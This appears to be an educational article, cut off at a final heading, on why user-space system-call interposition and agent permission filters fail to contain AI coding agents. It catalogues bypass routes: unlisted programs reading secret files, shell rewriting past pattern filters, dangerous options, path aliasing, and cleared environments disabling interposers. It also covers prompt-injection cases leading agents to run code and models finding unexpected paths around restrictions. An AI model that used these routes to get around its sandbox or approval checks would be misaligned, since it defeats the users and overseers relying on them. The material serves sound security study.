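# Why user-space interposition fails to contain a goal-directed software agent

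## What interposition is and what containment requires

User-space interposition restricts a program without changing it. A second program, running with ordinary privileges, intercepts the first program's requests to the operating system and allows or refuses each one according to a policy. A group at the University of California, Berkeley used this method in 1996 to run document viewers on files from strangers. Developers now put similar checks around AI agents, which are language models with tools that run commands, edit files and open network connections.

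The aim in both cases is containment, which means keeping a process (a running program) within a stated set of effects whatever it tries. It does not require the process to work properly. *Secure Environment, Java Security* (Brewer, 1998), lecture notes by a member of the Berkeley group, gives the goal as safety, not correctness. A contained document viewer may crash or draw nonsense, but it must not delete the user's mail. "Whatever it tries" is the demanding part of the definition, because a check that stops the usual way of deleting a file but leaves an unusual way open restricts the process without containing it.

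### One request on its way to the kernel

A program that needs to read a file cannot reach the disk by itself. Only the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, directly accesses files, devices and the network. Everything else runs in user space, with ordinary privileges, and depends on system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, start a program or connect to another machine.

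Programs generally make these calls through a function in a shared library, and that function is often thin, according to the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)*. To open a file, the function copies its arguments and a number identifying the call into the processor's registers, then executes an instruction that switches the processor into the kernel. One argument is the memory address of the file's name. The kernel reads the name, follows it through the directories to a file, checks whether the user may open that file, and returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file. Later reads and writes use this number instead of the name.

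Interposition means intercepting a request somewhere along this path in order to check, change or record it. The software that does this is called an interposer, or wrapper.

MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of notes for an operating systems course, explains why anyone would add an interposer when the kernel already checks permissions. The designers of Unix, the family of systems to which Linux belongs, wrote those checks to keep the users of a shared machine apart, so the checks depend on whose account a program runs under. A document viewer on Alice's account cannot damage Bob's files, but it can read or destroy everything of Alice's. An interposer adds a distinction between Alice and the programs she runs.

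According to the MIT notes, a system call does not carry all the information an interposer needs to decide whether to allow it. Whether a memory address is harmless depends on what the program has stored there. Whether a short file name is harmless depends on the process's working directory, and a longer path also depends on what each directory in it actually refers to. Descriptor 5 could be a photograph or a network connection. The kernel has this information, but an interposer outside the kernel has to obtain it or work it out.

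### Where a check can sit

The earliest place to interpose is before any system call happens. An AI agent often acts by writing a line of text for a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and a check can examine that line before the shell receives it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with such a check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the original rule, which let the agent read files freely but required the user to approve writes, shell commands and network access. This kind of check examines the text of the command but none of the system calls, which may number in the thousands, made by a program that the command starts.

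Interposition can also be done in a library. Most programs open files through a library function, so a developer can substitute a version that checks a policy first. One common way is preloading, in which the system's program loader inserts the developer's library into the process ahead of the usual one. Jain and Sekar, in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, describe the library approach as easy to build and very efficient, but reject it for security work because a program can skip the library and issue the system call itself. The substitute functions also share memory with the program they are supposed to restrict, so hostile code in the program can overwrite them.

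A tracer avoids both problems. It is a separate process that uses a kernel debugging facility, available on most Unix systems, to stop another process at its system calls and inspect it. Jain and Sekar describe what happens when a traced program opens a file. The program calls the library, the library switches into the kernel, and the kernel pauses the program and wakes the tracer. The tracer can examine or alter the program's registers and memory. The kernel then performs the call and wakes the tracer again, so that it can inspect the result before the program resumes.

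Each intercepted call requires two extra switches between processes. On a 350 MHz Pentium II, Jain and Sekar measured an overhead of 5 percent for a web server under light load and 35 percent under heavy load. This overhead gives developers a reason to intercept as few kinds of call as they can, which can leave gaps in what the check covers.

In the fourth arrangement, a small hook in the kernel catches the call, and a policy program in user space decides whether to allow it. The MIT notes describe this as a common design pattern and explain that user-space code is easier to write and configure and its bugs do less damage, while the kernel part has direct access to kernel state. Linux has a current version in seccomp, a facility for filtering system calls. A seccomp filter inside the kernel can suspend a call and notify a supervisor process, which examines the request and replies. The supervisor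 can see more than the filter, including the file name behind a memory address. But the Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". Its example of proper use is a supervisor that helps a process by mounting a filesystem the process lacks the privilege to mount.

| Place of the check | What it examines | Where the policy code runs | Type |
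|---|---|---|---|
| Before the command runs | Text of the command | User space, outside the contained process | User-space interposition |
| Library | Calls to library functions | User space, inside the contained process | User-space interposition |
| Tracer | System calls | User space, in a separate process | User-space interposition |
| Kernel hook with policy program | System calls, with kernel state that the hook supplies | User space, in a separate process | Hybrid |
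| Kernel | System calls at the entry point, or the operation itself | Kernel | Not user-space interposition |

The tracer counts as user-space interposition even though the kernel stops the traced process, because the operating system already provides the tracing facility and all the code the tool adds runs with ordinary privileges.

### Janus, as a tracer and as a hybrid

Janus, the Berkeley tool, has been both a tracer and a hybrid. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented the first version, which ran on Solaris and contained the helper programs that web browsers started to display documents and films. The design assumed that an application can do little harm if its access to the operating system is appropriately restricted. Under this assumption, the program may do anything within its own memory, so the monitor must run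 in a separate process. Janus refused any system call that no policy module had explicitly allowed.

The group decided against changing the kernel because users would have needed an administrator to install the change, and a bug in new kernel code could have opened the entire system. A user-level tool left the existing controls in place as a backup, so the group claimed that "even in the worst case, security cannot decrease". *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel's 2003 account of rebuilding Janus, describes an exception. Some programs start with full administrative rights and give them up through a system call. If an interposer refuses that call and the program ignores the refusal, the program keeps running with rights it was supposed to drop. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that behaved this way.

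The rebuilt Janus ran on Linux, whose standard tracing facility had too many limitations for security use. It therefore brought its own kernel module, mod_janus, and kept the policy program, janus, in user space. At startup janus reads a policy file listing the files and network resources it will allow. It then creates a child process, which gives up the resources it inherited, and attaches itself to that child before the child starts the application. Any further processes that the application creates come under the same policy. When the application tries to open a file, five things happen:

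1. The application makes the system call, and the processor switches into the kernel at the system call entry point.
2. A hook at the entry point diverts control to mod_janus, because opening a file is on the list of sensitive calls.
3. mod_janus notifies janus of the request and puts the application to sleep.
4. janus wakes, fetches the details of the call from mod_janus, compares them with the policy and sends back its verdict.
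5. If the verdict is to allow, the kernel carries on with the call as normal. If it is to deny, mod_janus aborts the call and the application receives an error.

Garfinkel compares the arrangement to a firewall, which regulates network traffic packet by packet. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a packet carries its contents with it and a request to open a file does not. janus approves or denies the request based on the file's name, and the kernel then finds and opens the file. Between these steps, another process may change which file the name refers to. Garfinkel documents several forms of this race.

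A single verdict on a call such as open also has to cover the reads and writes that follow. The 1996 version of Janus did not intercept reads and writes, on the reasoning that a process needs a descriptor to do either and can only get one from a call that Janus did check, such as open. This kept the tool fast, but it meant that containment depended on there being no unchecked way to get a descriptor.

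*A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) traces a different kind of check, one made wholly inside the kernel, through the MAC Framework, a part of the FreeBSD kernel that lets vendors add their own access rules. When a program writes to a file, the kernel function that handles the write locks the kernel's object for that file, calls the check, performs the write if the check succeeds, and only then releases the lock. The check receives the object itself, so it has no name to interpret, and the lock keeps the object's security label from changing between the check and the write. The framework deliberately withholds the data being written from the check, because that data sits in the program's memory, where it could change at any moment, and a rule that depended on it would be unsafe.

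The kernel version lacks the protection that attracted the Berkeley group to user space. Jain and Sekar note that an error in checking code that runs in the kernel can corrupt unrelated processes or crash the machine.

### Anderson's three conditions

The standard for judging all these arrangements predates them. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel studied whether existing systems could support that safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that they could not. The systems' designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents and errors, whereas the panel considered a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run arbitrary programs.

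Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the conditions.
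- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness the builders can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

The report then applied the conditions to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register served as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran without the register's check, which broke the second condition. Counting GCOS III as part of the mechanism would break the third, because it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. As for tampering, several teams had already penetrated the system.

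The size condition is needed because evidence that a mechanism contains a process has to come from examining the mechanism, which is only feasible if the mechanism is small enough. Anderson's remarks on penetration teams show why attacking the mechanism can't provide that evidence. A team can find a flaw by breaking in, but a failed attempt establishes nothing because the team may have missed flaws.

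By this standard, a library interposer fails on both tampering and invocation. A check on command text fails on invocation because it has no control over what the command does after it starts. A tracer does better because its memory is separate from that of the process it watches. However, Jain and Sekar point out that a tracer typically runs with the same privileges as that process, so it needs protection in case the process tries to kill it.

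Janus was also small, with about 2,100 lines of code in the 1996 version and under 2,000 in the later version's mod_janus. But a short program can be hard to verify if its correctness depends on a large one, and verifying Janus meant checking its code against every kernel rule it tried to reproduce. For example, Janus at first kept its own record of the type of network connection each descriptor represented, and that record could stop matching the kernel's. According to Garfinkel, experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and various others looked it over, but the mistake survived for several years until a rewrite exposed it.

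Hybrids and kernel hooks are harder to judge by eye. Watson's 2007 paper *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* compares two diagrams. One shows a reference monitor between resources and their consumers, and the other shows a system call wrapper between processes and the kernel's services. The diagrams look the same, which Watson describes in the caption as a "misleading visual congruence". The wrappers ran in the kernel, where processes could not tamper with them. They were on the path of every system call and required no complex changes to the kernel, so they appeared to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

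The wrapper and the kernel are separate pieces of software, and each handles the request separately. The wrapper runs at every call, but Anderson required a check on every reference, which happens later and deeper in the kernel, when the file is opened. Watson traces the failures to this separation, which he says also makes the diagram so appealing. Moving a check into the kernel is therefore not enough. The MAC Framework's check and the wrappers of 2007 both ran there, but only the MAC Framework's check was part of the operation it governed.

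Anderson generally saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. Interposition is a retrofit by design, and its main attraction is that it leaves both the application and the operating system unchanged.

### Three kinds of contained process

How much of Anderson's standard a tool needs depends on what it has to contain, and there are three rather different cases.

A buggy program might overwrite the wrong file or fill the disk, but the bug does not adapt to the interposer. A check that covers the likely accidents is useful even if it leaves gaps, because a bug will hit a gap only by chance.

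An attacker may have taken over the program. Goldberg and colleagues considered this case. A document from the internet could exploit a flaw in the viewer, and they required that an attacker who controlled the viewer still be unable to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the rest of the system. Gaps matter a great deal here because the attacker is looking for them.

The process may instead be a goal-directed agent, software that chooses its next action by what brings a goal closer. Its code may be working as intended, with no attacker involved. Anthropic divides the risks from its own agents into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model and attack from outside. On misbehavior, it says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are "better at finding unexpected paths to a goal". Some of those paths go around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An agent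 can also have bugs, and an attacker can take it over by planting instructions in something it reads, so one process may present all three cases.

Agents do not call for a new standard of containment. Work on containment already assumed hostile code in 1972 and again in 1996, and a mechanism that met Anderson's conditions would hold against an agent for the same reasons that it would hold against an attacker. Anthropic similarly points out that passwords and keys that never enter the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an intruder.

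An agent changes who searches for gaps and how much effort the search takes. The attacker the Janus group imagined had to find a gap beforehand, write a document that exploited it, and get someone to open the document. That takes skill and a motive, and many gaps in many tools must have gone unused because nobody had both. An agent encounters the refusal while it is working. It reads the error message before choosing its next step, and another attempt takes a few seconds of computing.

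The first Janus's handling of repeated refusals illustrates the difference. Solaris allowed a refused call to return only the error code for an interrupted call, and some programs responded by repeating the call indefinitely. Goldberg and colleagues therefore had Janus kill a program after 100 refusals in a row for the same call with the same arguments, on the assumption that it would make no further progress. That assumption was sensible for a document viewer, which could only repeat the call. An agent that changes its request after each refusal would never reach the limit.

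## Filters on file names and command text

The easiest policy to write is a list of names. A denylist names the files, programs or commands to refuse and allows everything else. An allowlist does the reverse. With either, the interposer compares text in the request with text in the policy, which works only if the text determines what the request will do. On Unix it often doesn't, because one file can have many names, the same name can lead different processes to different files, and a program's name is a poor guide to what it will do when it runs.

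### One file, many names

The kernel finds a file by following a path. An absolute path starts at the root of the file system, and a relative path starts at the process's working directory. Either can pass through a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path, which the kernel then follows. The same file can therefore have many names, and a policy that forbids the file has to recognize all of them.

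The usual remedy is to convert every name to a canonical path, the single full name left after resolving all shortcuts and links, and to compare only canonical paths. Janus at first did this conversion in user space, and did it incorrectly. In an example from Garfinkel, a program requests "../foo", the file foo one directory up, and Janus has to match it to /tmp/foo, the name in its policy.

Janus has harder problems than resolving the dots in a path. If the last item is a link, whether Janus should follow it depends on the request, since opening a link opens the file it points to but deleting a link deletes only the link. Unix also lets a process with enough privilege adopt another directory as its root, so the same absolute path can lead Janus to one file and the program to another. Some names change their meaning by design. On Linux, /proc/self holds information about whichever process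 reads it, so a path through that directory could lead Janus to information about itself instead of the program it was watching.

The Janus programmers overlooked a few of these details. A quick search of recent bug reports found serious mistakes in how several network services handled the same conversion.

They fixed this by leaving path resolution to the kernel. When the rebuilt Janus fetches a file name from a program, its kernel module calls the kernel's path-resolving code on behalf of that program. The result reflects the program's own root and working directory, and it stays correct if a later kernel changes the rules for resolving paths. The change also made the policy program several hundred lines shorter. Solaris already had a system call that resolved paths for user-space programs, but Garfinkel points out that it did not solve the problem of differing views of the file system.

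A filter can fail even when it resolves a path to its correct canonical form. Unix allows one file to have two full names of equal standing, known as hard links, and resolving one never produces the other. Another process may also change a link after the check, and resolving the path doesn't prevent this race.

*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) describes the same faults in coding agents, which vendors have since fixed. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, protected its configuration files by path, but some Windows spellings of those paths got past the protection. Claude Code had a flaw in which path prefixes collided. A check that looks only at how a path begins can mistake a folder called project-old for part of a folder called project.

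Claude Code now checks two names for each file its tools open, the one the agent asked for and the one it resolves to. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows access applies only if both names match, while a rule that denies access applies if either does. If the names disagree, Claude Code refuses access or asks the user. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule written through a linked directory did not cover the same files under their real location. On macOS the system directory /etc is such a link, so the gap affected ordinary rules.

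### One program, many names

A rule about a program has the same weakness, because programs are files. System administrators ran into this with sudo, the standard Unix tool for letting selected users run commands with an administrator's rights. Hall (2004), in *sudoers question*, asked the sudo mailing list for help with a policy that let developers run everything except a list of commands that included eight shells. The developers got around it by running a shell installed in another directory, or by copying a shell to a directory of their own and running the copy. Hall had assumed that a rule naming a shell would cover every copy of it.

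Debian's sudoers manual warns that subtracting commands from a general permission is "generally not effective", and that administrators should treat such restrictions as "advisory at best". A user with general permission can get around them by copying a forbidden program, or by writing a new one, which no list can include in advance.

Spangler (2004), in *Ldif format*, explained on the same mailing list that the sudo developers had dropped denied commands from one form of the configuration before its release, because the number of ways to get a shell was effectively infinite and the feature would give administrators "a false sense of security". An administrator in that discussion still wanted the feature because, he argued, it stopped beginners and gave him grounds to reprimand anyone else he caught. Both benefits depend on the user either lacking the skill to get around the rule or having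 a reason to fear a reprimand. Many of his users came from Windows and had trouble without a graphical interface.

Adding arguments to the rule makes it more precise but introduces new mistakes. sudo joins all of a command's arguments into one string before comparing them with a pattern, so a wildcard can match spaces as well as letters. The sudo manual gives the example of a rule meant to let operators display log files whose names differ only in their endings. Because the wildcard can match text beyond the end of the file name, operators can list any other file after the log in the same command and display that too, including the file of encrypted passwords.

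### Allowed programs that run other programs

Even a filter that identified every program correctly would miss indirect execution, in which an allowed program starts another program or carries out instructions it reads. Many text editors can open a shell, and a Python interpreter runs whatever script it is given. A rule that allows the editor or the interpreter therefore also allows many actions not listed in the rule.

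Claude Code handles part of this by removing certain wrappers and applying its rules to the command inside. A wrapper is a program that only runs another command, for instance with a time limit. The list of wrappers is fixed and omits the tools that developers use to run commands inside a prepared project environment. A rule allowing one of those tools allows any command after it, including one that deletes files. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command they want to permit.

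Removing wrappers doesn't help when the instructions are in a file. Anthropic's rules on reading and editing files cover Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes as file commands, but not a script that opens the file itself. This is a large exception for a coding agent, because most of its job is writing and running scripts. An agent that is allowed to edit a test and run the test suite can execute any code it puts in the test, and the command that starts the suite is the same whatever that code does.

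A command's options can also get it past a filter. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) examined agents that approved a command if its first word was on a list of safe commands. Most ran commands without a shell, so tricks with shell punctuation failed. But many did not check the options after the command's name, and some ordinary programs have options that make them start another program or write a file. Trail of Bits got three production systems to run code of its choosing, each with a single prompt.

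Vendors that do check the options have found it hard to catch every dangerous one. Plaskett lists ten published flaws that let an agent skip a permission prompt, nine in Claude Code and one in OpenAI's Codex. In most of the Claude Code cases, either a command treated as read-only could write or execute, or an attacker could smuggle a command in through the arguments. Anthropic regularly removes dangerous entries from its lists of read-only commands and safe options, and Plaskett found that the company had compiled them carefully. The flaws arose because the task is so large: it requires knowing what every option of every listed program can do.

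### What a rule matches and what its author wants to prevent

In June 2026, a research team formalized this mismatch for denylists applied to AI agents that work by running shell commands. They define a deny rule as a predicate, or true-or-false test, on the text of a command and its arguments. They define an operation as a change in the state of the system, such as a particular file ceasing to exist. Reading a file also counts as an operation, because the file's contents appear in the command's output.

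Take a denylist L, a host computer h and an operation o. If L refuses at least one command that would perform o, the team treats o as something the author meant to block. L blocks o fully when the following holds:

> For every command c on h and all arguments a: if running c with a performs o, then L refuses c with a.

If some command performs o and L does not refuse it, L blocks o incompletely, and the team calls the missed command a bypass.

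The first half of the condition concerns which programs the host has and what they do, while the second concerns text. Only the author's knowledge of the machine connects the two. Installing another program can break that connection even if the list stays the same, because the program may add another way to perform the operation.

The running example is a real project's denylist, written to keep an agent from reading environment files. These files often hold passwords and access keys, and their names conventionally end in .env. Each rule pairs a program that displays files with a pattern for the file's name. The rule blocks a command that matches both, but the agent can still display the file, including any passwords in it, by using a program that isn't on the list.

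An unlisted program can print the file even if it has no flaw and doesn't resemble the listed programs. It may have a quite different purpose and print the file as a by-product. The effect is the same as with a listed program, but a rule that examines only text can't detect it. The pattern for the file's name has the same weakness, because a command that searches a whole directory can read the file without naming it. Adding the missing program to the list blocks that program but not the next unlisted one.

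### How often denylists miss a command

To find out how common such gaps are, the team collected 1,709 denylists containing 13,332 rules from public projects on GitHub. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code (sampled at random from more than 24,000 projects), 573 were for OpenCode and 136 were for Codex. The team examined seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner. They left out network access because checking its effects would have required modeling the machines at the other end.

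Their tool, ShellSieve, used a language model to read each command's documentation and propose operations that the command might perform. It then ran the command in a sandbox on a marked file and checked for the effect. A read was confirmed if the marker appeared in the output, and a deletion if the file was gone. When a proposal failed, the model received the error and could revise the proposal up to five times. Because ShellSieve counted only effects it had observed, the model's mistakes could make it miss a gap but not report one that didn't exist.

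The team calculated a separate fragility rate for each of the seven operations, counting only those of the 1,709 denylists that tried to block that operation. The rates ranged from 69.0 to 98.6 percent, so for every operation, more than two thirds of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command.

A single missed command makes a list fragile, so the rates alone don't show whether the lists were nearly complete. For most operations they were not, because authors would have to add too many commands.

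| Operation | Fewest commands to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Even the most thorough of the fragile lists missed 200 commands that can read files. But few programs change permissions, so an author with a good reference manual could probably add the missing ones in an afternoon. A denylist is more reasonable for an operation that few programs perform than for one that nearly every program performs.

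The team also looked at why commands were missing from the lists. Less widely used commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that the people who wrote the lists did not know about them. Commands that perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that perform only one. The team takes this as a sign that people leave versatile commands off on purpose because they need them for other work. That may be so, but a command that performs several operations also has more chances to count as a bypass, which would produce a difference even without deliberate omissions.

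These figures probably understate the number of gaps on the test machine, a standard Debian Linux installation, because the language model is unlikely to have found them all. They may also overstate how often rule authors failed to achieve their aims, because the team inferred those aims from the rules and didn't interview anyone. A developer who forbids one deletion command because an agent once misused it may not want to prevent deletion in general. The study would count that developer's list as fragile even though it would do what the developer intended.

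Whether a command that the denylist misses will run depends on the other checks in place. Claude Code applies its deny rules first, then the rules that require a prompt, then the rules that allow commands. In the default mode, it usually asks the user before running a command that matches none of these rules. But it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, and users can choose modes with fewer prompts or none.

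Checking every command on the machine took three hours and cost $25 in language model fees. Anyone who wants a complete list could use the same method, but the list would have hundreds of entries and would be accurate only for one machine on one day.

### Allowlists

The obvious fix is an allowlist, which blocks every program that isn't on it, including programs its author has never heard of and copies of forbidden programs under new names. Forgetting an entry then causes an interruption instead of a breach. This fixes the flaw that the GitHub study measured.

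Allowlisting commands does not by itself prevent indirect execution. The agents that Trail of Bits broke into all had lists of permitted commands. Security Affairs' *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* describes a test of Cline, an open-source coding agent, in which planted instructions led the model to attempt a deletion through an option in a file-search program. Cline's controller approved the command because the program was on its allowlist. The list needs to be narrow enough to exclude such uses, which takes a lot of work to maintain.

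*Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's attempt to build an allowlist for Claude Code. He wrote templates with more than 80 patterns and spent a week adjusting colons, spaces and wildcards. The prompts kept coming, and he eventually replaced the patterns with a broad permission. An allowlist printed in the article admits any Python command. A Python developer can hardly leave that entry out, but it makes most of the others irrelevant for containment, because a Python script can read, write or delete whatever the user can.

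### Parsing the command properly

Some filters fail earlier, because they examine the text before the shell has processed it. A shell strips quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, runs commands nested inside other commands and splits the line at certain symbols, so the command that runs may differ from the text the filter checked. An agent called Hermes, for example, had an approval check that compared raw commands with 30 forbidden patterns. In 2026 the security company Adversa AI got past this check by having the shell rewrite the text. The company then looked at ten other popular open-source agents and found that only Continue defended against such rewriting by design, though the others did not all fail in the same way.

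Continue breaks the command into words much as a shell would before comparing it with its rules. It requires permission for commands that contain variables, and it examines nested commands separately. Codex is stricter and, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by a few simple connectors. If the script contains anything more complicated, such as a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats all of it as one command. Rules that allow or forbid one part of the script then no longer apply, so a harmless part can't get the rest approved, and the decision falls to the other controls.

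Parsing resolves the disagreement between the filter and the shell only if the filter's parser behaves exactly like the shell's. Janus had the same difficulty with paths, where one piece of software also had to reproduce the behavior of another. PowerShell, the Windows command shell, has a marker that switches off its normal parsing for the rest of the line. Plaskett describes a flaw in Codex, which did not model this marker correctly, so a command that appeared only to read could write a file. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for the editor VS Code, acknowledges a similar problem: the editor parses zsh and fish commands with the grammar of a different shell, bash, and can miss differences in syntax.

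A filter can ask the user about any command it can't fully parse, which reduces the risk but adds interruptions. Claude Code does this, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Even a perfect parser can only determine which program will run and with which arguments, not what the program will do, so the gap between text and effect in the environment-file example remains. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Anthropic makes the same point about its rules for shell commands.

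### Asking the user

A filter can also pass doubtful cases to the user, who knows what the task was. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the user requested the deletion or it would be a disaster, so a longer list or a better parser cannot separate the two cases.

Approval prompts require the user's attention. Plaskett regards fatigue as a major concern because people who face constant prompts may approve them without reading, and later measurements of approval rates are relevant to how serious this is. Even a careful user sees only the command in the prompt, and if it starts a script, they have to open and understand the script to know what they are approving. Approvals also accumulate, because when a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, it saves a new allow rule for the whole project. Users therefore write part of the allowlist in the middle of other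 work.

Microsoft offers a language model that can make some of these decisions for the user. The model assesses each request and sends the ones it does not approve to the user, which reduces the number of prompts. Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes. Like the user, it has to predict a request's effect from a description of it.

*Running codex safely* describes how OpenAI combines command rules with a sandbox in its own use of Codex. The rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox without approval, and the sandbox restricts everything else. A command that matches no rule stays in the sandbox, so a missing rule does much less harm than it would if the rules were the only barrier. An overly broad rule still matters because it lets commands run entirely outside the sandbox.

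## Interposers loaded into the contained process

A filter on command text has no control over a program after it starts. An interposer loaded into the program can check each request as the program makes it, including requests from a script that no command rule mentions. It is also fast because it runs in the program's own process. But it shares the program's memory, and it can check only processes that have loaded it.

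### Preloading and the cost it avoids

A developer preloads a library on Linux by naming it in an environment variable, a text setting that a process normally passes to the programs it starts. When a program starts, the dynamic loader, which loads the program's shared libraries, reads this variable and puts the named library ahead of the usual ones.

This avoids a tracer's switches between processes, which are expensive. Jain and Sekar found that tracing added 26 to 38 microseconds of processor time per call on their 350 MHz machine. Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues (2023), in *zpoline*, measured 31 microseconds on a 2.9 GHz server. The two groups measured different things, but tracing has clearly not become cheap as processors have become faster. Yasukata and colleagues compared it with three methods that keep the check in the program's own process:

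| Method | Where the check runs | Time to intercept one call |
|---|---|---|
| Tracer | Separate process | 31,201 ns |
| Kernel trap that returns control to the process | Same process | 1,156 ns |
| Rewritten system-call instructions | Same process | 41 ns |
| Preloading | Same process | 6 ns |

These differences are decisive for a busy server. Yasukata and colleagues ran a small web server that did little except make system calls, and its throughput was 98.9 percent lower with a tracer than with preloading. An AI agent spends much of its time waiting for a language model, so a tracer would slow it less, although the builds and test suites it starts can make a great many system calls.

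### Rewriting the system-call instructions

Jain and Sekar rejected library interposers because a program can skip the library. A preloaded check can also miss system calls from an ordinary, benign program that uses the library for everything. Yasukata and colleagues point out that glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, often makes system calls from internal functions that preloading cannot replace.

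Binary rewriting deals with this by changing the instructions that enter the kernel. On x86-64 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, such an instruction is two bytes long. A jump to an arbitrary address in the interposer needs at least five bytes, so putting one in its place would also overwrite the instructions that follow.

zpoline, the tool that Yasukata and colleagues built, gets around the size limit with a two-byte instruction that calls whatever address a certain processor register holds. Before every system call, the program has already put the number of the call in that register: 0 to read, 1 to write, 2 to open a file and so on. The rewritten instruction therefore lands at address 0, 1, 2 or another address below about 500. zpoline fills this stretch of memory with instructions that do nothing and puts a jump to the interposer at the end. Wherever execution lands, it runs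 on to the jump. The interposer then finds the call's number and arguments in the registers, just as the kernel would have.

zpoline searches the program's code once, before the main part of the program starts, so it misses code that the program loads or creates later. lazypoline, a tool by Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, in *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, finds the instructions as they run. It uses Syscall User Dispatch, a Linux facility that stops a system call at the entrance to the kernel and sends a signal back to the process. The interposer handles the first call from each place this way and rewrites the instruction, so later calls from there go straight to the interposer.

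Jacobs and colleagues tested zpoline and lazypoline on a compiler that translates C code in memory and runs it immediately. They added one system call to the C code. lazypoline recorded the call, but zpoline did not, because the compiler had not yet generated the instruction when zpoline searched the program.

### Calls that never reach the interposer

*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examines zpoline and lazypoline and describes five pitfalls. Two of them, bypass and overlooked calls, let system calls escape the interposer, which violates Anderson's condition that the check always be invoked.

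Both tools normally use preloading, so they depend on the environment variable that names their library. A program can bypass them when it starts another program, because it decides which variables to pass on. If it drops this variable or passes an empty environment, the loader doesn't load the library, and the new process runs without the interposer and without any error being reported.

Harmless software can also disable an interposer. Gómez Moreno and colleagues first encountered the problem in their own test suite. A utility they wrote to check that interposition worked started a program with an empty environment, which switched off the interposer being tested. Programmers clear the environment for good reasons, such as keeping a parent process's passwords from its child processes, and they may never have heard of the interposer.

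*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) puts a guard inside the processes of AI agents but contains the agents with a separate operating-system sandbox, which hides the host's other files and closes nearly all network access. The benchmark tests how well language models can edit the weights of neural networks, and the guard tracks the computations that each agent runs on those weights. If an agent tries to bypass the guard, the system flags the run, which then scores zero until a person has reviewed it.

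A preloaded tool that misses some processes can still be useful for catching mistakes, but containment requires it to cover every process. An agent that runs build tools and test suites starts many processes whose environment it did not choose, so some could run without the interposer even before it has refused any of the agent's requests.

lazypoline is also open to a different form of bypass, because a process can turn Syscall User Dispatch off with a system call and lazypoline does not prevent this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Syscall User Dispatch*, the kernel itself turns the facility off whenever a process creates a child or starts a new program. lazypoline turns it on again in the child. After a new program starts, however, it can only do so if the loader has loaded lazypoline again, which brings back the dependence on the environment.

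Interposers miss some system calls even in processes that load their library. Gómez Moreno and colleagues found that ls, a simple utility that lists files, makes over 100 system calls before the interposer's library loads. Most programs do nothing dangerous at that stage, but attackers have often targeted the loader. zpoline can also miss system call instructions that are already present when it searches the code. x86-64 instructions vary in length and sometimes have data between them, so a search that starts reading at the wrong byte misinterprets what follows.

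Both tools miss a few requests, such as reading the clock, that Linux answers through code it places in the process's own memory, without entering the kernel. This matters less for containment than for tools that have to record everything a program does, since reading the clock does not change a file or open a connection.

The other three pitfalls concern damage to the program:

- **Mistaken instructions.** The two bytes of a system-call instruction can also occur by chance in data or inside a longer instruction. zpoline may rewrite them there and corrupt the program. lazypoline rewrites only bytes that the processor has executed as a system call, but an attacker who controls the program's flow can make the processor execute the wrong bytes.
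- **Lost crashes.** Linux normally leaves address 0 empty, so a program that follows an empty pointer crashes at once. Both tools put code there. They can still make mistaken reads and writes fail, but under lazypoline a mistaken jump to address 0 ends up in the interposer. zpoline catches such jumps with a table that covers the entire address space, which uses extra memory.
- **Rewriting during execution.** lazypoline changes instructions while other threads of the program may be running them. It does not guarantee that a thread sees both bytes change together, so the thread may execute a mixture of old and new.

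These faults are less serious for containment than a missed call, but they matter because a developer is likely to remove an interposer that corrupts programs.

### Memory shared with the program

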